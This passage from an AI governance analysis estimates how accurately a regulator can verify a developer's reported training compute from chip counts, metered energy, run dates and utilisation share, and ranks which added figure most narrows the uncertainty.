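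The formula gives too much weight to very large discrepancies because it treats large errors as being as rare as a bell curve implies. If the share were known, the formula would make the report of 2 × 10^25 almost certainly false. But analysts also make blunders, as when Epoch AI mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another in Wisconsin. Nobody has measured how often such blunders happen. If they produced a tenfold gap for one honest developer in 20, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 20, even if every dishonest developer showed such a gap. A suspicion of 10% could then rise to 69% at most. If they did so for one honest developer in 100, the limit would be 92%.

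A suspicion of 20% may be enough to justify asking for job records, since that takes little effort. A fine needs much stronger evidence. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates cannot give complete assurance when the developer supplies the information behind them.

### Which missing figure would help most

The same variances show what a regulator should ask for. Each row of the table removes the errors that one exact piece of information would eliminate:

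| Added information | 90% factor if the share is unknown | 90% factor if the share is known |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 1.81 |
| Dates of the run | 2.41 | 1.77 |
| Metered energy during the run | 2.15 | 1.46 |
| Number of chips | 2.11 | 1.40 |
| Share used for the run | 1.81 | |

The share is the most valuable figure. For rented chips, the cloud provider could supply some of the information needed to calculate it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that providers report each customer's total compute twice a year, supported by billing and utilisation records. These reports would not separate a customer's training run from its experiments, so the regulator would still need the developer's job records.

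The number of chips comes next, because knowing it removes the need to estimate both the IT power and the power per chip. Epoch AI also trusts its power estimates more when they start from a chip count than from cooling equipment, although chip counts are harder to obtain.

Metered energy helps almost as much. According to Parshall, the best billing meters are accurate to between 0.1% and 0.5%, so the reading adds almost no error. It removes the uncertainty about IT power and running time, but the analyst still needs the share, the MFU and the power each chip drew. If the equipment runs at 80% of its rating, each chip draws about 1,160 watts rather than 1,450. Baker and colleagues point out that metering only the AI chips would avoid having to account for other equipment.

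Exact dates hardly narrow the range, because the analyst in this case already knew them to within about 10%. They would help more if the analyst had only the usual estimate of two to four months. A fast meter like the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated might provide both the dates and some evidence about the share.

If the regulator knew the share, the chip count and the dates, only the MFU would be uncertain. The 90% factor would fall to 1.35, and the range would narrow to between 1.6 × 10^26 and 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, not much wider than the 30% margin that the Commission allows developers. To narrow it further, the regulator would need the run's actual speed from the developer's logs, which would normally also contain the token count needed to calculate the compute directly.
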